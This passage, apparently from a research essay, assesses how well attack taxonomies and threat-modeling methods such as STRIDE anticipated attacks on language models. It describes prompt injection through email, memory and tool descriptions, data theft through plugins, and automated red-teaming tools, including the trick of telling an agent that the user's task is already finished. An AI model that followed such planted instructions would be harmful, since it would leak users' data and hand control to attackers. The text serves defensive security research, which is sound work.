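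*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a similar test on a detector. The researchers removed every example of one type of jailbreak from the training data, then checked whether the detector could still recognize that type. It usually could, though it did worst on appeals to ethics, the type least like the others, and missed 8% of them. This is better evidence for recombination than any sorting done after the fact, because the detector could have failed. But the test used only jailbreak prompts, so it shows that one kind of persuasion resembles another and can't be used to draw conclusions about attacks through memory or tool descriptions.

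The opposite reading is that categories written after the attacks will fit anything. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorted 133 incidents from May to November 2025 into nine categories and reported that all of them fitted. The "Misuse" category holds 61% of the incidents and includes jailbreaks, prompt injection, deepfakes and disinformation. A category that broad has the same weakness as the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

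Different schemes can also cover much the same attacks. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) sorts 17 jailbreak methods into six categories and suggests that these cover most current attacks. PIAtlas also has six categories, which cover nearly everything, but the two sets share little beyond obfuscation because most of the categories in *JailbreakRadar* describe how the attacker finds a prompt. Broad coverage is therefore weak evidence that a scheme has found the real divisions between attacks.

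Damianakis and Psounis looked for those divisions without using the labels, by computing embeddings of the test templates and having a program group similar ones. In their map of the results, two templates with exactly the same techniques landed in the same group 98% of the time if they came from the same test suite, but only 0.3% of the time if they came from different suites. Pairs picked at random landed together 15% of the time. Each suite's style evidently affected the grouping more than the techniques its attacks shared with those in other suites. A finer grouping matched the labels better than sorting the templates by test suite did, so the classes seem to reflect real differences between attacks, but a program cannot yet recover them reliably from the text.

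The recombination reading is convincing for attackers' wording, but much less so for the rest of an attack. Of the nine families of later attacks, PIAtlas can distinguish only computed strings, many-shot jailbreaks and gradual conversations by their wording, and it leaves out the turn structure that makes those conversations gradual. The other six families differ mainly in features that PIAtlas leaves out. Images, stored memory and tool descriptions are ways of delivering the text, theft and forced overcomputation are goals, and self-spreading concerns what happens after the attack succeeds. A developer in 2023 who knew all six classes could have guessed how a planted memory might be phrased, but would have had no reason to check stored memory for attacks.

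A fairer test of the six classes would measure whether they help people find attacks they would otherwise miss. Damianakis and Psounis have started on this with a program that uses PIAtlas to vary injections against recent models, including GPT-6 Sol. They report a high success rate when the program could try repeatedly, but they have not yet compared the program with one that searches without the classes.

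## What is known about the foresight of threat modeling

Damianakis and Psounis have not yet shown that their six classes help anyone find attacks they would otherwise miss. Evidence for threat modeling in general is similarly limited. Many companies practice it, but few researchers have measured how many threats it identifies, and even fewer have compared those threats with later attacks.

### How STRIDE works

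The best-known method is Microsoft's STRIDE, a checklist named after six kinds of threat:

- **Spoofing:** pretending to be another user or program.
- **Tampering:** changing data or software without permission.
- **Repudiation:** doing something and being able to deny it.
- **Information disclosure:** getting hold of private data.
- **Denial of service:** making a system unavailable to its users.
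- **Elevation of privilege:** gaining access that the system normally withholds.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe the method in four steps. First, the analyst draws how data moves between outside users, running programs and stores of data, and writes down assumptions, such as whether an attacker can listen in on a connection. Second, the analyst matches each part of the drawing with the kinds of threat it is open to. A running program is open to all six kinds, but an outside user only to spoofing and repudiation. Third, the analyst consults a "threat tree" of specific threats, which Microsoft provides for each match, and discards any that the assumptions rule out. Finally, the analyst documents the remaining threats.

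STRIDE fits attacks on language models rather awkwardly. For example, an attacker might email a planted instruction to an email assistant, and the model might obey it. An analyst who diagrams the assistant would ask whether someone could tamper with messages on their way to the model, but this email arrives exactly as written. Although "elevation of privilege" covers the result, an analyst would think of this attack only after suspecting that a model might follow instructions in an email.

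When Iyer and colleagues adapted STRIDE for their grid, they left out spoofing and repudiation, which they thought did not apply to attacks through a model's inputs. That is debatable for spoofing, because planted text often imitates a system message. STRIDE's six headings are nearly as broad as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Most of the useful detail is in the threat trees, which include only threats that somebody has already thought of.

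### What students found and missed

Scandariato and colleagues were the first to measure how well STRIDE works. Over three years, 57 students in the last year of a master's degree in computer science used it to analyze a system for publishing digital newspapers. They worked in teams, with about 50 pages of documentation and Microsoft's threat trees. The researchers scored each team's report on two measures:

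precision = correct threats reported ÷ all threats reported

recall = correct threats reported ÷ all threats that applied

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41, in 10 teams | 16, in 4 teams |
| System | No security controls | Controls on login and access |
| Average precision | 81% | 76% |
| Average recall | 36% | 31% |

In the first two years, the average student team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. One team found 53 of 55 threats, while another found 8 of 60. Excluding the best team, average recall was about 29%. Teams that spent more time did not find more threats. The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed, although teams that rated the search as harder tended to do better.

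These figures measure thoroughness more than foresight, because a threat counted as overlooked if it was in the threat trees and applied to the system but was missing from the team's report. The students therefore missed nearly two thirds of the applicable threats in a catalogue they had in front of them. They would presumably have done worse on attacks that no catalogue yet described. The result also suggests that a developer with a good list of attacks in 2023 could easily have overlooked much of it.

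Professionals might do better than students, although these students had more training in threat modeling than most practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly had no more than two hours. The study also had no group that worked without STRIDE, so it can't show whether the checklist helped.

### Threat modeling for AI systems

Researchers have since adapted threat modeling to AI. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three methods from 2024 on a real product, in which a small company used language models to read customers' emails and PDF attachments and to write market reports. They applied each method to the parts of the system that used AI, then compared the threats it identified with the 2025 edition of OWASP's list.

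All three methods identified disclosure of sensitive information, poisoned data and overuse of the model. The method based on STRIDE did not identify prompt injection, even though the product read email from strangers. It did include "evasion", in which an attacker alters an input to change a model's behavior, so a more generous grader might give it some credit. None of the three identified excessive agency, supply chain weaknesses or improper output handling. EchoLeak depended on the last of these.

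ThreatFinderAI, the method with the broadest results, draws its threats from MITRE ATLAS and another OWASP catalogue. This makes it practical, but it also leaves the method with the same gaps as those catalogues. Scoring methods against OWASP's list has the same drawback as scoring them against Microsoft's threat trees, because a method gets no credit for a threat that the list omits. The evaluation also covered only one product, and researchers decided which threats matched which headings.

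Language models can also produce threat models, but there is little evidence of how well they do it. Only three of the 21 studies in *LLMs in DevSecOps* (2026), a review of language models in secure software development, concern threat modeling and security planning. The review concludes that structured prompts and task-specific training can improve on simple prompting, but that the tests cover too few kinds of system for the results to generalize.

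Other studies test smaller parts of threat modeling. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five models classified mobile network threats using the six STRIDE categories, and the best was right 72% of the time. Those models are well behind today's, and labeling a threat someone else has found is much easier than finding one.

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* describes a better test. The researchers gave the designs of two deliberately vulnerable applications to an assistant based on a language model and to Microsoft's own tool. They could count how many of the planted flaws each tool helped to uncover, without relying on experts to agree on a complete list of threats. But the makers of such applications can only plant flaws they already know about. A test of foresight would need a threat model that was written before the attacks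 appeared and not revised afterward, so the dated classifications of 2022 and 2023 are useful.

### How much access attackers really have

A threat model also predicts what attackers will be able to access. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) report a survey, conducted between April and July 2023, of 271 people who worked on AI in industry. They asked whether outsiders could see or change the training data, query the model, see its answers or obtain the model itself, and compared the replies with the assumptions in published papers on six well-known attacks.

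Each of the six attacks was possible on at least some of the systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than they would in practice. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker changed 10% to 30% of the training data. About 72% of the practitioners said outsiders had no access to their training data, and only 7% said it was public. Attackers could sometimes still poison the data by tampering with the public sources a company collects it from. Evasion attacks that require full access to the model would have been possible on 4% of the systems, compared with 35% for those that require only access to its inputs.

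Companies also tended to allow outsiders either very few queries or an unlimited number. The attacks in eight of 11 papers on evasion without access to the model's internals needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 5% of practitioners reported a limit in that range. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on the roughly 24% of systems that had a higher limit or none.

The survey covered older kinds of machine learning, and Grosse and colleagues did not recruit people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it can't show how realistic the research on prompt injection is. Some of that research clearly makes the same mistake. AgentPoison, for example, needs a victim whose request contains the attacker's trigger phrase. By contrast, Greshake and colleagues realized that an attacker using indirect injection needed less access than most people had assumed.

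### Forecasts that someone went back to check

People often make predictions about cybersecurity but seldom revisit them, as the research firm Cyentia complains in *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts*. This is also true of AI. The best-known early forecast of AI threats is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), by 26 experts. They forecast rapid growth in cybercrime and in the misuse of drones over the following decade, according to the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*. Searches found no study that scores their forecasts against later events, though one may exist.

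*Generative AI Misuse* (2024) analyzed 200 media reports of misuse and demonstrations of abuse from January 2023 to March 2024. It mentions the 2018 forecast as earlier work, but it used the cases to build a taxonomy of tactics rather than to grade old predictions. The cases provide some of the material needed to grade them.

The forecast about cybercrime looks right in direction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively use general-purpose AI. But the forecast of "rapid growth" is hard to grade because it gave no number, and there is little systematic data on how common AI-generated scams and fraud are.

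The closest thing to a proper review covers cybersecurity in general. In 2018, a center at the University of California, Berkeley, helped write four scenarios for 2025. Merrill and Weber (2025) reviewed them for the university in *Cybersecurity futures 2025*. They credit the scenarios with anticipating sudden advances in AI and the struggle between governments over chips. They also list what the scenarios missed, above all the rise of ransomware.

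Merrill and Weber attribute the growth of ransomware to a new business model, in which its makers rent it to other criminals. The scenarios had concentrated on technology and paid too little attention to incentives. Attacks on assistants' memories developed in a similar way. Greshake and colleagues worked out the technique in 2023, but the first well-documented users outside research were companies that wanted free advertising.

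This review is candid, but it comes from the institution that produced the scenarios, and scenarios are so loose that their judges have a lot of freedom. For instance, Merrill and Weber put attacks through suppliers among the things they "couldn't have seen" and ransomware among the things they should have seen, but someone else might have divided them differently.

### Whether prediction is the right test

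Merrill and Weber also argue that scenarios cannot predict the future precisely, and that their purpose is to bring out decisions people can make now. The same defense applies to threat modeling, which is meant to improve a design, and a good design can stop attacks that nobody predicted. A company that removes an assistant's ability to send email doesn't need to know how an attacker would have abused it. A successful warning may even look mistaken later, because the company fixed the weakness and the attack never came.

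Scandariato and colleagues found a little evidence that threat modeling improves designs. In the third year of their study, the four teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, they assumed that the system would have a way to check who its users were. Afterward, they asked for passwords that were hard to guess, sessions that expired, monitoring of suspicious logins, and second layers of protection in case the first failed. These teams had overlooked about 69% of the threats in the catalogue, so an incomplete threat model can still be worth making. But there were only four teams and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending longer on the system.

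The foresight share is biased against such warnings because it doesn't count attacks they prevented. But anyone whose prediction failed can claim that their warning prevented the attack. To support that claim, they would need to show that a product changed after the warning and before any exploit.

Rehberger stole email through ChatGPT's plugins less than three months after the first paper by Greshake and colleagues warned about indirect injection. That left very little time to redesign anything, and Zapier added its confirmation step only after the theft. ChatGPT's memory is a fairer test of whether developers acted on the warnings, because OpenAI had a year between the warning and the feature's launch. It still let the assistant save notes without asking the user first.

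Some later defenses preceded particular exploits. ChatGPT mostly resisted when Rehberger first tried to plant memories through web pages in 2024, and Microsoft had added several filters to Copilot before EchoLeak. But by then researchers had publicly attacked real products through planted text, so the companies may have been reacting to those attacks rather than to the original warning.

No clear public case therefore shows that the early warnings about indirect injection changed a product before anyone had exploited the weakness. This is fairly weak evidence that the warnings had no effect, because companies rarely explain their design decisions, and outsiders would not hear of a risky feature that a company quietly dropped. But some developers clearly had not heard the warnings. In a paper published in July 2026, more than three years after the warning, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues described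 showing their results to seven people who worked on the email product. One replied that prompt injection "was a real eye-opener".

The argument about successful warnings also applies only to warnings that never came true. It does not excuse a classification for leaving out an attack that did happen, and low foresight scores come entirely from attacks that had no specific warning.

### Searching near known attacks

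Developers who doubt that anyone can foresee attacks may prefer to search for them through red teaming, in which testers play the part of the attacker. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) compares ordinary evaluation to rerunning a program's existing tests, and red teaming to finding bugs and writing new tests for them.

Automated red teaming can produce thousands of successful attacks, but many of them may be the same attack. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers ran two attack tools against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then trained two copies of the model, each to resist one tool's attacks, and tested both on three kinds of attack that neither had seen.

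| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks on which the tool succeeded | 69% | 33% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after training, at worst | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defense. The test was small, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which the untrained model was easy to attack, so the exact rates mean little. But the result was the same in three of the four setups.

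They think repetition is part of the reason. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse it. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but these compare wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

The training system PIPETTE sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards its attack tool for finding a technique it has not used before. This is a good use for a classification, because the categories steer the search away from techniques already found. Standard attacks on agents trained with PIPETTE succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hardest tasks. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, so it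 is unclear how much of the improvement came from more varied attacks.

Even a varied search covers only what the tester lets it change, which the threat model determines before the search begins. A program that rewrites planted emails cannot show that a tool's description can carry the same instructions unless it can also change the description. Verma and colleagues, for example, left attacks on models that accept images out of their 2024 threat model, a year after Bagdasaryan and colleagues had steered LLaVA with a picture. That was a reasonable way to keep a survey manageable, but a red team that adopted the same scope would not have tested any images.
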